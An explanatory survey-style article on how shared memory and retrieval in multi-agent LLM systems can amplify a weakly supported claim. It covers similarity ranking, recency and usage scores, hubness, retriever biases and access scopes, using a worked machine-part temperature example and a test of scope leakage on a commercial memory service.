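# Reliability of shared memory and retrieval in multi-agent AI systems

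## What is shared agent memory, and when is a stored claim well supported?

Shared agent memory is a store of records that several AI agents write to and retrieve from, either during one task or across separate sessions. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) working in a loop. It takes in a message or the output of a tool, chooses an action, and starts again with the result. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any information it needs must be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A project that runs for weeks or involves a dozen agents soon produces more text than fits in that window, so developers give agents an external store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without such a store, which works out the directory layout again every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build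 on Friday.

When several agents share a memory store, each can build on what the others have found. This saves work, but it can also spread errors, because agents repeat what they retrieve and may save the repetition. Many agents can then retrieve the same claim many times, even though it rests on a single weak source. Most studies that measure this gap between how often a claim appears and how well it is supported date from 2025 and 2026. Many are preprints that test invented scenarios, so their figures hold for the set-ups tested and only tentatively for systems in daily use.

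### The cycle of writing, managing and reading

Du describes agent memory as a loop of reading, management and writing. At each step, the agent retrieves stored records that seem relevant to the current input, and the LLM chooses an action based on the input, its goals and the retrieved text. The agent then writes to memory using the input, the action and the resulting feedback. Management happens between reading and writing, and rarely consists only of appending records. A well-designed system also summarises records, removes duplicates, ranks records by priority, resolves contradictions and deletes records.

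The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the same cycle into formation, evolution and retrieval, and notes that the three need not run at every step. Some systems read the store only once, when a task begins.

Someone or something has to decide what goes into memory and what comes out. Du distinguishes fixed rules, such as "summarise every so many turns" or "discard records older than so many days", from designs that let the LLM call memory operations as tools and designs that train the model to manage its store. In all of these, what an agent reads affects what it does and then what it writes, so one bad entry can keep causing problems for many steps.

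For example, suppose six agents, A to F, share a store while they collect the specifications of a machine part. Agent A reads a web page and stores "the part is reportedly rated to 90 °C". Agents B, C, D and E each read that entry during their own work and store a restatement of it. Agent F reads the manufacturer's datasheet and stores "70 °C", which is true. The store now holds five entries for the false value and one for the true one, but each value has only one source, the web page for 90 °C and the datasheet for 70 °C. Nobody has attacked the system, and every agent has done roughly what its designers would want, which is to record what it learned.

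### Private notes, messages and a common store

If agent A had kept its notes private, agents B to E would never have seen the web page's figure in the store. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory shared by several parties, points out that most earlier benchmarks treat memory as a private cache, where a failure mainly affects one user.

Direct messages are the other alternative. A message goes from a known sender to a known recipient at a known moment, so B would at least know that the figure came from A. Hu and colleagues recount that early multi-agent frameworks gave each agent a separate memory and relied on explicit messages between them. This kept agents from interfering with one another's records, but it also produced redundancy, fragmented context and heavy message traffic as teams grew. Developers then turned to central stores, shared documents and "blackboards" (common workspaces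 that every agent can read and write), and ran into clutter, agents competing to write, and a lack of rules about who may see what. The boundary between messages and memory is not sharp. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, treats the message pools of older frameworks, where agents post messages and others pick up those that concern them, as effectively shared memory.

An entry in a shared store can affect another agent only if that agent looks in the store after the entry is written. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports experiments in which all agents whose tasks depended on a partner listed the store's contents at the start, when it was still empty. The partner's first entry typically came one step later. Whether an agent looked again depended largely on one clause in the wording of the set-up. With the clause, agents running on GPT-6 Astra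 reached a partner's entry in all 50 valid runs of each of two implementations. Without it, they did so in 1 run out of 50 in each. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 runs out of 50 even with the clause. Agents that share a store therefore don't necessarily share knowledge, and a false entry that spreads widely in one team could go unread in another.

A shared store also raises questions that private notes do not. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) list several in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*: which agents may retrieve a record, what happens when two agents write contradictory facts, how outdated records stop being treated as current, and whether anyone can trace a record to its writer. They regard these as old distributed-database problems in a new setting.

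### How an agent finds an entry

A store may hold millions of records, but an agent can read only a few. A component called the retriever chooses which ones, usually by similarity search.

The retriever relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Rated to 90 °C" and "withstands up to 90 degrees" get similar lists, while a note on delivery dates gets a different one. The system computes a list for each entry when an agent writes it. When an agent later asks "What temperature can the part take?", the retriever computes a list for the question and looks for the entries with the closest lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. It is 1 when two arrows point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are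 at right angles.

The retriever then ranks the entries by this score and returns the "top k", where k is a number, usually small, that the designer sets. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) returns five entries per query, and the service that Margalit and colleagues describe allows at most 20. Large stores commonly use a faster, approximate version of the search, and many systems add keyword matching or filters on dates and tags.

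Joining such a search to a language model gives retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from text fetched at the time of the question rather than only from what it learned in training. Du traces the method to work from 2020 that paired a text generator with a document retriever. Shared memory uses many of the same methods on different material. Hu and colleagues write that classical RAG draws on static collections maintained by others, whereas agent memory keeps taking in what agents themselves produce. They add that this distinction has blurred, since newer retrieval systems update their collections too. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) presents its shared repository of agents' past work as an extension of RAG from documents written by people to documents written by agents. This change matters for reliability because an agent that answers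 from shared memory may add its answer to the collection that the next agent searches.

A similarity score measures relevance, so it cannot show whether "90 °C" or "70 °C" is the correct answer to the question about temperature. Both are relevant, and better embeddings would not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues give each entry an identifier, its content, the agent that owns it, a setting for who may see it, references to the sources and earlier entries it derives from, an optional trust label and further metadata. A score computed from the content alone uses none of the other fields, so the retriever can rank an entry first even when its source is unreliable or has already been withdrawn.

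### What three systems store, and who can read it

Designs differ widely in which of those fields they keep and how they use them. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe their company's product, which stores short facts that an LLM extracts from conversations. For each new pair of messages, the LLM receives a running summary of the conversation and, in the tested configuration, the ten preceding messages, and picks out the facts worth keeping. The software then fetches the ten stored facts most similar to each candidate. The LLM chooses one of four operations: add the candidate, update an existing fact with it, delete a fact that it contradicts, or change nothing.

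In the machine part example, the LLM might use this step to delete "90 °C" when "70 °C" arrives, or to delete the true value when a later entry restates 90 °C. It decides by comparing the candidate's meaning with the stored facts, without seeing the web page or the datasheet. Mem0 was originally developed for conversations between a user and an assistant, and Margalit and colleagues group it with systems that mostly assume a single agent with few limits on what it may retrieve. Researchers have since used it as a shared store for teams of agents.

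*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from the consultancy Accenture for systems with several users and several agents. It divides the store into a private tier, which only the originating user can draw on, and a shared tier. Every stored fragment carries a fixed record of when it arose, which user and agents contributed to it, and which resources (databases, tools, document collections) they consulted. An agent working for a user may read a fragment only if the user may call every agent that contributed to it and the agent may use every resource that went into it. From the fragments that the agent may read, the system retrieves the top few in each tier by cosine similarity.

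Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the design on benchmark questions with simulated users. In one test, five users asked six specialist agents questions about 609 news articles. With a fully shared memory, average accuracy stayed above 90%. When half of the questions overlapped between users, the agents consulted their knowledge bases up to 61% less often than with isolated memories. Fewer lookups are the main attraction of shared memory, but they also mean that agents return to the original documents less often. An agent that reuses an entry without opening its source cannot notice when the entry misreports it.

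Margalit and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor Caura.ai, describe MemClaw, a commercial service that keeps memory for many customer organisations at once. Each entry records its content, the agent that wrote it, the organisation and agent group it belongs to, its status, and links to entries that replace it. It also has one of four scopes: a single agent, a defined team, the whole organisation, or a restricted set of readers under an explicit policy. Such records should prevent what the researchers call "provenance collapse", in which agents retrieve a fact that nobody can trace to a writer, a source or a date.

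Collaborative Memory uses the record of an entry's origin mainly to decide who may read the entry. The same record could help assess how good the evidence for the entry is, but that takes further work, starting with defining clearly what to measure.

### Four properties of a stored claim

An entry is one record. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, whatever its wording, and several entries can state the same one. The store in the example holds six entries about the part's rating and two claims. Four things about each claim are easy to run together:

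| Property | "Rated to 90 °C" | "Rated to 70 °C" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often agents have retrieved it | At least four times (B, C, D and E) | Not yet |
| How many entries state it | Five | One |
| How many independent sources support it | One (the web page) | One (the datasheet) |
| Whether it is true | No | Yes |

Each property can change while the others stay the same. If another agent reads A's entry and writes nothing, the entry gains a retrieval. If an agent copies the entry into the store, the store gains an entry but no new evidence. If a laboratory heats the part and reports failure just above 70 °C, the true claim gains an independent source, even if nobody retrieves the report. If the manufacturer redesigns the part, the true value may change while the store stays the same.

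The four also have to be measured differently. The first can be read from a log of reads. The second requires someone to decide which differently worded entries mean the same thing. The third requires the lineage of each entry, the chain of copying or derivation that leads back to its original source. The fourth requires information from outside the store.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system along these lines. Six agents work over a shared store for six rounds on fictional scenarios. The store logs each write and retrieval, the scenario fixes in advance which sources copied which, and a separate grader decides whether a sentence asserts the false or the true proposition. The grader ignores citations, so a false statement counts as false even when it cites nothing. Even in this system, lineage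 was hard to trace. The researchers knew how the original sources were related because they had written them, but they could not tell from the log which retrieved claim an agent was restating when it wrote a new one. They had to rely on the agents' own declarations, which were incomplete.

Whether two entries are independent also depends on the question. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, observe that two entries from one source can complement each other for one query and repeat each other for another. For example, a note on temperature and a note on dimensions from the same datasheet both help an agent decide whether a part will fit and work inside a hot enclosure. If both notes were on temperature, they would count as one piece of evidence about temperature.

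A count of sources doesn't settle the matter by itself either. In the example the count is tied, and 70 °C is preferable because the manufacturer is a better-informed source than an unnamed web page. Lin and colleagues account for this separately from the count by giving each source a reliability weight, which draws on whether the entries record a direct observation, how reliable the writing agents have been in the past, and what type of source the information originally came from. A claim is well supported, then, when it is backed by reliable sources that did not copy one another or share a common origin. Such a claim can still be false, since datasheets contain misprints, and some true claims have little or no support.

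Frequent use of a claim doesn't show that it is well supported either. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that influenced it, and note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. If a seventh agent, G, retrieves "90 °C" and sets an oven to 85, the entry explains why G chose that setting but doesn't justify the choice.

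If the store kept a reference from each entry to its parent, software could follow E's restatement back to A's entry and from there to the web page. If it kept only the text, G may find five statements on one side and one on the other, with nothing to show that four of the five came from the first. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that, as agents summarise and recirculate reports, the agreement between the reports can become easier to see than the evidence they have in common.

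## Which stored claims does a retriever return most often?

A retriever returns only the k entries with the highest scores, so a difference of a hundredth of a point can determine whether every agent that asks a question reads an entry or none of them does. Most systems score an entry at least partly by how closely it matches the question, and many add terms for its age, its importance or how often agents have used it.

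### Similarity to the question

The usual starting point is cosine similarity. If q is the embedding of the question and m the embedding of an entry, then

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so only their directions affect the score. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) gives a more general score that multiplies each memory's cosine by a weight between 0 and 1, and notes that conventional designs set all the weights to 1.

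Suppose an agent asks the store with six notes about a machine part what temperature the part can take. A's note and its four restatements score 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82, and F's note from the datasheet scores 0.79. If k is 5, the retriever returns only the five false notes, and the agent never sees the true figure. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the same question to the same store returns the notes in the same order. Raising k to 6 would include the datasheet note, but only until another agent stores a restatement. Rewording the question might change the order, but the five false notes are so similar that their scores will tend to rise and fall together.

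Lin and colleagues describe this crowding as a general tendency of similarity search to pick too many correlated memories and too few of the independent ones that could correct them. Any method that weighs only the retrieved entries then lacks the evidence it needs. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) gives a rough formula for the chance that a search finds a particular document, exp(−MρV), where MρV grows with the density of competing documents and the volume of space that the search covers. The chance is 37% when MρV is 1 and 5% when it is 3. The formula describes how popular topics push out rare ones, but near-copies of a claim crowd a region of the space in much the same way.

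### Recency and importance

Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, introduced a score with two further terms. They filled a simulated town with characters run by an LLM. Each character has a growing list of memories, and the software scores every memory against the character's current situation:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is cosine similarity. Importance is a whole number that the LLM assigns when the software stores the memory, from 1 for something mundane, such as brushing one's teeth, to 10 for something "extremely poignant", such as a break-up. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory. The software rescales each term to between 0 and 1 before adding the three together. The full formula allows a different weight for each term, but Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1.

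A memory's recency score decays with the time since its last retrieval, so each retrieval makes the next one more likely. After 200 hours without retrieval, the score is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and a single retrieval restores it to 1.

Suppose, for example, that the shared store used this score and that all six notes had the same importance. An agent retrieved the 90 °C notes an hour ago, while the datasheet note has gone unused for 200 hours. Suppose too that the store is large, with recency values from almost 0 to 1 and cosines from 0.06 to 0.86. After rescaling, the best copy scores about 0.09 higher than the datasheet note in relevance and about 0.63 higher in recency. If the next agent words its question so that the two swap places in relevance, with the datasheet note at a cosine of 0.86 and the copy at 0.79, the copy still scores about 0.54 higher overall. Under these assumptions,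 the datasheet note would rank below the copy even for this second question after about 19 hours without a retrieval.

In the simulated town, each character had its own memory list, so one character's retrievals did not affect the others' rankings. If a shared store kept a single last-retrieval time for each entry, a retrieval by one agent would raise that entry's ranking for all of them. This effect is limited because only the latest retrieval counts, so a hundred retrievals today would raise an entry no higher than one.

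The importance term reflects how striking a memory seems when it is written, so it doesn't measure support either. Simsek (2026) points out in *When to Forget* that later results never update it. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) states that most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

### Counting how often agents use an entry

In some systems every retrieval counts. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, built a memory for a companion chatbot and borrowed the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

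R = e^(−t/S)

R is the fraction of the memory that remains, t is the time since the last recall and S is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0, so the memory then fades more slowly. In the machine part example, four recalls would give A's note a strength of 5. Five units of time after the last recall, its R would be e⁻¹, or 0.37. A datasheet note of the same age that no agent had ever recalled would have an R of e⁻⁵, below 0.01. Zhong and colleagues wanted a companion chatbot whose forgetting seems natural, so they use R to decide what it forgets. They call the model exploratory and highly simplified. In a store of technical facts, the same rule would tend to drop the datasheet note first.

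Newer systems also use access counts to help decide what to keep. *Memory OS of AI Agent* (2025) computes a "heat" score for each segment of conversation, a weighted sum of how often the software has retrieved it, how long it is and how recently it was last retrieved. When the store is full, the system removes the segments with the lowest heat, while segments with a heat above 5 move into long-term memory. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) keeps the forgetting curve but makes strength grow with the logarithm of the access count, so the first ten retrievals add slightly more than the next ninety. Its formula also counts confirmations, so a copied claim would gain strength if the software counted a restatement as a confirmation.

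Other designs include past use in the ranking itself. *CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) multiplies each memory's cosine similarity by a weight. Each round of conversation multiplies every weight by 0.99, and a memory that matches the current question gains 0.2, up to a maximum weight of 1. One match makes up for about 20 rounds without one. A matching memory gains weight even if it doesn't reach the top k, so the datasheet note, in sixth place, would match a question about temperature and gain as much as the copies did. The rule therefore favours topics that come up often over those that come up rarely, more than it favours the copies over the datasheet note.

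The effect in Lai's test was small. After 100 rounds on a benchmark of 76 memories, those that had matched at least one question had an average weight of 0.644, compared with 0.605 for those that had matched none. The figures need some caution because the experiments used a single random seed, and two worked examples described as falling below the matching threshold of 0.25 have scores of 0.31 and 0.35.

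*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) lowers the score of a memory that reaches the pool of candidates but not the agent's context. For most memories, the loss grows with each consecutive miss, up to a cap. With an illustrative decay rate of 0.9, three misses in a row multiply the score by 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, which leaves 53% of the original. The datasheet note would lose score this way each time an agent asked about the temperature.

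A system can also reuse its past judgements of relevance. Some retrievers pass their candidates to a reranker, a model that reads the question with each candidate and scores how well they match. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) proposes storing these scores and using them to estimate scores for question-candidate pairs that the reranker hasn't read. This reduces the number of LLM calls, but a mistaken score could also affect later searches.

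Rules like these can reinforce themselves, and some designers try to correct for this. *MEMOIR* (2026) estimates how much a retrieved memory contributed to an answer from the share of the memory's words that reappear in the answer. Because memories already retrieved get more opportunities to earn credit, it adds a bonus for memories that the agent has rarely seen. If an agent answers "90 °C", notes containing that figure get a high contribution score whether or not the answer is right.

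Simsek keeps two counters for each memory, one for successful tasks in which the agent retrieved it and one for failed tasks in which the agent retrieved it. The memory's score, called Memory Worth, is the share of those tasks that succeeded, and it starts at 0.5 before any agent has retrieved the memory. Simsek proves that the score converges to the true success rate under several conditions, including that every memory always has some minimum chance of being retrieved. A retriever that returns only the five top-ranked memories would never return the datasheet note, so the note's score would stay at 0.5.

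In Simsek's main simulation, the software drew 8 of 100 memories at random for each of 10,000 tasks. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the memories' true usefulness, which Simsek had set in advance, but this was close to a best case. In another simulation, some tasks were harder than others, and memories used for hard tasks got low scores for failures caused by the difficulty. The correlation fell to about −0.33. A third simulation used the scores to help choose which memories to retrieve, and retrieval did not concentrate on a few of them. Runaway concentration is therefore not inevitable, at least when the software picks memories partly at random.

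Success can also be a weak test of a claim. Agents that rely on the 90 °C notes will keep succeeding as long as no task heats the part above 70 °C. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the count of how often agents reuse a memory separate from a verifier's score, which is based on outside evidence or checks. If the two were combined, a rising score could mean only that agents had kept using the memory. Once agents write their answers back to memory, the same ranking rule can also affect how far an error spreads.

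### Making room for an entry that differs

A retriever can also penalise repetition. Maximal marginal relevance, a standard rule in information retrieval, picks entries one at a time. It starts with the entry most similar to the question. For each later place it gives every remaining entry d the score

λ × sim(d, question) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

where s runs over the entries already picked, and it takes the entry with the highest score. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1, the rule reduces to ordinary similarity ranking.

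Suppose that the five 90 °C notes have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, and that the datasheet note has a similarity of 0.80 to each of them. The copy at 0.86 takes the first place. The leading candidates for the second place are then:

| Candidate | Similarity to the question | Highest similarity to a picked entry | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next copy | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.050 | 0.670 |
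| Datasheet note | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.005 | 0.631 |

With λ at 0.5, the datasheet note comes second, so the agent sees both figures. With λ at 0.9, the penalty is too weak and the copies still fill all five places. In this example, the datasheet note makes the top five whenever λ is below about 0.83.

The assumed similarity of 0.80 may be too low. "Rated to 70 °C" and "rated to 90 °C" differ by one digit, and an embedding model may give them nearly identical vectors. If the datasheet note also had a similarity of 0.95 to the copies, every candidate would get the same penalty, and the retriever would pick the copies over the note at any λ above 0. The rule is most likely to help when the conflicting entry also differs in its wording or adds other details.

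Selecting for diversity can show an agent that stored claims disagree, but it doesn't test their truth either, so the agent still has to work out which side has the better evidence. If five agents had copied the correct figure and one had stored a wild guess, the same rule would promote the guess. It would also penalise four of five reports from laboratories that had independently measured the same limit, because it measures only how alike the texts are, not whether one derives from another.

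### Entries that come up for unrelated questions

A single entry can be returned for many unrelated questions, a pattern called hubness. This differs from crowding, in which many similar entries compete to be returned for one question. Researchers measure hubness with the k-occurrence count, which *NeighborRetr* (2025) defines as the number of times an item appears among the k nearest neighbours of other items. For a store, N_k(x) is the number of questions whose top k results include entry x. If Q questions each return k entries from a store of n, the average count is kQ/n. With strong hubness, a few entries have counts far above that average and most have counts at or near zero.

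A retriever returns some claims more often than others partly because a vector that lies centrally can be close to many other vectors at once. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that this imbalance grows with the number of dimensions, as measured by both the Gini coefficient (a standard index of inequality) and the skewness of the retrieval counts.

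Suppose a store holds 100,000 entries and agents ask 7,000 questions, each of which returns ten entries. That makes 70,000 results in total, so each entry appears 0.7 times on average, and at least 30,000 entries never appear. If 97,000 entries never appeared, the other 3,000 would appear about 23 times each on average. Even that imbalance would not be due to hubness alone, since an entry that answers none of the questions would not be expected to appear.

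*Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (2021) reports an extreme case in software that works out the grammar of a sentence by looking up similar examples. One of the 204,585 stored examples was among the ten nearest neighbours of 19,407 out of 25,148 queries, whereas the average example was a neighbour for about 1.2 queries. The system ranked examples by dot product, which favours long vectors because, unlike cosine similarity, it doesn't divide by length. Switching to cosine tended to suppress these frequently returned examples, called hubs. Stores that rank by cosine may therefore be less affected, although *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists several studies that found troublesome hubs in word and text embeddings. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) also found hubs in searches for videos by text description. Across several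 models, a few videos came up extremely often and others never did.

In a shared store, an entry may be retrieved often more because of its position in the embedding space than because it is useful. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a scanner for such entries, called hubs. The scanner found 90% of deliberately constructed hubs while flagging 0.2% of the items. Detecting a hub doesn't show whether its claim is true.

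### Wording that raises a score

How an agent phrases a claim also affects its rank. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested this with Wikipedia passages in which annotators had marked facts, such as where a person studied. They turned each fact into a question and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect. For example, one document contained only the sentence with the answer, while the other continued with the rest of the article. Each comparison used 250 questions and a paired statistical test to check whether the retriever consistently scored one kind of document higher.

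The retrievers most strongly favored short documents, documents with the answer at the start, and documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did. They also favored documents that repeated the name, though less strongly. For one retriever, Dragon+, the test statistic for matching short names was 16.6, and anything above 1.97 would have been significant. A large statistic shows that a preference is consistent, but not how many places an entry would gain in a real ranking.

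Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the effects in pairs of documents. One document in each pair named the subject of the question several times but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after it. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs. The best result came from ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model than most of the others. When the researchers added a false answer to the first document, the retrievers they tested scored it higher every time, and LLMs given that document answered worse than with no document.

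The combined test was deliberately harsh, since few stores would contain a useful sentence surrounded by eight irrelevant ones, but milder versions probably occur often. A short note that opens with the part's name and gives a temperature has most of the features that raised scores, while a datasheet extract with the rating in its ninth line has few of them, even though it is the better source. When an agent condenses a document into a short note, the retriever may therefore be more likely to return the note than the document.

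Several researchers have claimed that retrievers are also biased toward text written by LLMs, an effect known as source bias. In 2024, Dai and colleagues found that neural retrievers can rank LLM-written passages above human-written ones with similar meanings, according to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). *Perplexity Trap* (2025) traced the effect to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. LLMs tend to produce predictable text, and the retrievers scored it as more relevant than it was.

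Later tests contradict both the general claim and this explanation. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) compared retrievers at different stages of training and on different data. Training on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages, consistently produced a preference for LLM text, and training on LLM-written collections strengthened it. Training on NQ320K, a human-written set, shifted the preference towards human text, while training on SciFact, a scientific set, had no consistent effect. Perplexity did not predict which passages the retrievers preferred. *Relevance Supervision* also points to training, because a retriever can learn to favour surface features that happen to accompany the label "relevant" in its training data.

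On this evidence, the bias depends on the retriever, and a developer can test for it. It matters most in a store that mixes original documents with agents' notes, where the retriever could rank a restatement above its source. In the machine part example, agents wrote all six notes, so a preference for LLM text would not favour either temperature.

### Sets of entries that one vector cannot retrieve

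Better training might remove some of these biases. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked whether there are results that no amount of training could produce. A store of n entries contains C(n, k) different sets of k entries. To return a particular set, the retriever needs a query vector that scores every member of the set above every other entry, by a margin of at least 2γ. Weller and colleagues show that the query vectors for any two sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of such points fit in a space of d dimensions, which gives

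C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ at 0.1, a retriever needs at least 425 dimensions to be able to return every set of 100 documents from a million, and at least 3,296 for every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most in web-scale search have fewer than 1,000. For agents that read only a few entries, the minimum is much lower, at 52 dimensions for every set of ten from a million. Practical requirements may be higher, since the bound does not account for the difficulty of learning the embeddings from language.

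The LIMIT dataset tests real models on 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes. It has 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models put fewer than 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results. Even in a version with only 46 documents, they did not get every correct document into the first 20.

Researchers disagree about whether the number of dimensions explains these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough for the small version of LIMIT when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, yet models with far more dimensions failed on it. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) argues that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026)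 cites two studies that found geometry was not the main difficulty in LIMIT, and reports that retrievers often perform far below what the arrangement of the document vectors would allow. It argues that learning to turn a question into the right vector can be the hard part. For a store that returns five entries, this problem seems more pressing than the bound set by the number of dimensions.

Other kinds of search have different weaknesses. BM25, which ranks documents by matching words, scored almost perfectly on LIMIT. Replacing the items in the small version with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and that of Qwen3, an embedding model, by 38.9%. Multi-vector models, which keep several vectors per document, did better on LIMIT than single-vector models but did not solve it. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions and documents,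 a single vector would have to be exponentially large, while several vectors of moderate size are enough.

An LLM that reads the documents directly can avoid the problem in a small collection. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, and it matched every question to the right documents. In a large store, the LLM would normally rerank a shortlist from a search that uses less compute. If the shortlist held only the five notes with the 90 °C figure, the LLM could reorder them but not add the datasheet note.

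## How does routing decide which agents see a claim?

Routing determines which store an agent's question goes to and which entries the agent may receive, so the retriever can rank only those entries. Margalit and colleagues model retrieval as a function of the query, the agent asking, the rules in force and the time. Two agents can therefore ask the same service the same question and get different answers.

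Suppose in the machine part example, agents A to E work in purchasing and F works in engineering. F stores the datasheet note in a scope that only engineering agents can search. The purchasing agents then retrieve only the 90 °C copies, however well the note would rank. If those copies are in a scope that only purchasing agents can search, F never sees them and has no reason to think they need correcting.

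### Four ways to divide a store

The simplest arrangement is one store open to every agent. Every agent can then retrieve a new claim, and also the evidence against it if that evidence ranks high enough. Du finds that most current multi-agent frameworks either share everything this way, which exposes private information, or give each agent a store only it can read, which stops knowledge from moving between agents.

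Designs with private and shared tiers, such as the one by Rezazadeh and colleagues, fall in between. *AIM* (2026) enforces the boundary in the search index, so one user's search cannot reach another's private entries. A false note or a correction in a private tier then affects only its owner. If F keeps the datasheet figure in a private tier, the other agents go on reading 90 °C.

Access can also follow an agent's role or task. Du suggests that a project manager agent could read summaries of a developer agent's work without seeing the code changes behind them. *RCR-Router* (2025) selects the parts of shared memory that suit each agent's role and fit within a text limit. Such rules can separate a claim from its evidence even when nobody has marked anything as private. For example, a router might send a datasheet only to engineering agents, but send a one-line note that the part tolerates 90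 °C to almost every agent because it looks widely useful.

In the fourth arrangement, a trained model or an LLM routes claims. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) distinguishes systems where a central orchestrator chooses the memory sources, those where each agent decides how much to read, and those where the memory's structure determines the choice. G-Memory, an example of the last kind, finds related records in a graph and trims them into a separate view for each role. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) trains two gates for agents that work on a query in turn. A retrieval gate selects what the next agent sees, and a write gate determines whether that agent's output enters memory. If the write gate discards the datasheet reading, no later agent can retrieve it, regardless of role.

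### Exposure over six rounds

Sharing a false entry can multiply the number of times agents read it. As a rough calculation, a private entry that one agent reads once per round gets 6 reads over six rounds, while a shared entry that six agents each read once per round gets 36.

These counts of potential reads assume that the entry is stored before the first round, every agent searches in every round, the retriever returns the entry each time, and nobody removes it. Real counts will usually be lower. In the test system of Li and colleagues, which also has six agents and six rounds, a stored claim becomes readable only in the next round. An entry written in the first round can therefore be read in only five rounds, which lowers the counts from 6 and 36 to 5 and 30. If the retriever returned the entry in only half of the searches, the original counts would fall to 3 and 18.

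The ratio stays at six to one in all these cases only because the calculation assumes that just one agent would have encountered the false claim without sharing. If all six agents had read the same web page and kept private notes on it, they would also have read those notes 36 times in total. Reading the claim also doesn't mean that an agent believed it. Li and colleagues measure a false entry's reach, which is the number of distinct agents that retrieved it, and separately test whether a later answer asserts the claim. Reach can't exceed six here, however many rounds the agents run.

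Sharing also gives agents more chances to read a correction. In an open store, the datasheet note would have up to 36 reads. In an engineering scope that only F reads, it has six, while the five purchasing agents have 30 chances to read "90 °C" and none to read "70 °C".

### What happened when researchers tested scopes on a live service

All of this supposes that scopes work as designed. Margalit and colleagues tested whether they do on MemClaw, the commercial memory service described earlier. They start from four ways in which shared memory can fail:

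- **Unauthorised leakage:** an agent retrieves an entry outside its scope, as when a customer-support agent finds billing notes meant for finance.
- **Stale propagation:** one agent updates a shipping address and others keep using the old one.
- **Persistent contradiction:** two incompatible statements both stay retrievable, and agents have no principled way to choose between them.
- **Provenance collapse:** nobody can trace an entry to its origin.

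Their test harness, ArgusFleet, sends requests to the live service and compares the replies with what the rules should allow. The main tests ran on 30 May 2026 in one newly created customer account.

To test for leakage, the harness set up four fleets, or groups, of six agents. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself, and all 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Of the 192 searches, 28 should have succeeded and 164 should have found nothing. The service returned the secret in 72 of those 164 searches (44%), even though each request named the asking agent's fleet as a filter. It also failed to return the secret in 4 of the 28 permitted searches. Margalit and colleagues describe the 164 as cross-fleet searches, but the design implies that 20 of them came from members of the writer's own fleet looking for its private secret.

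An agent that knows an entry's identifier can also fetch it directly, without searching. In the harness's tests, an agent with a low trust level could open another fleet's entry, even though the service's rules reserved it for agents with a higher level. The software identified the agent correctly but then checked only which customer it belonged to. The company fixed this the next day, and in a new test the service refused all 36 fetches of this kind. The new test didn't cover searches, so it doesn't show whether the 44% figure has changed.

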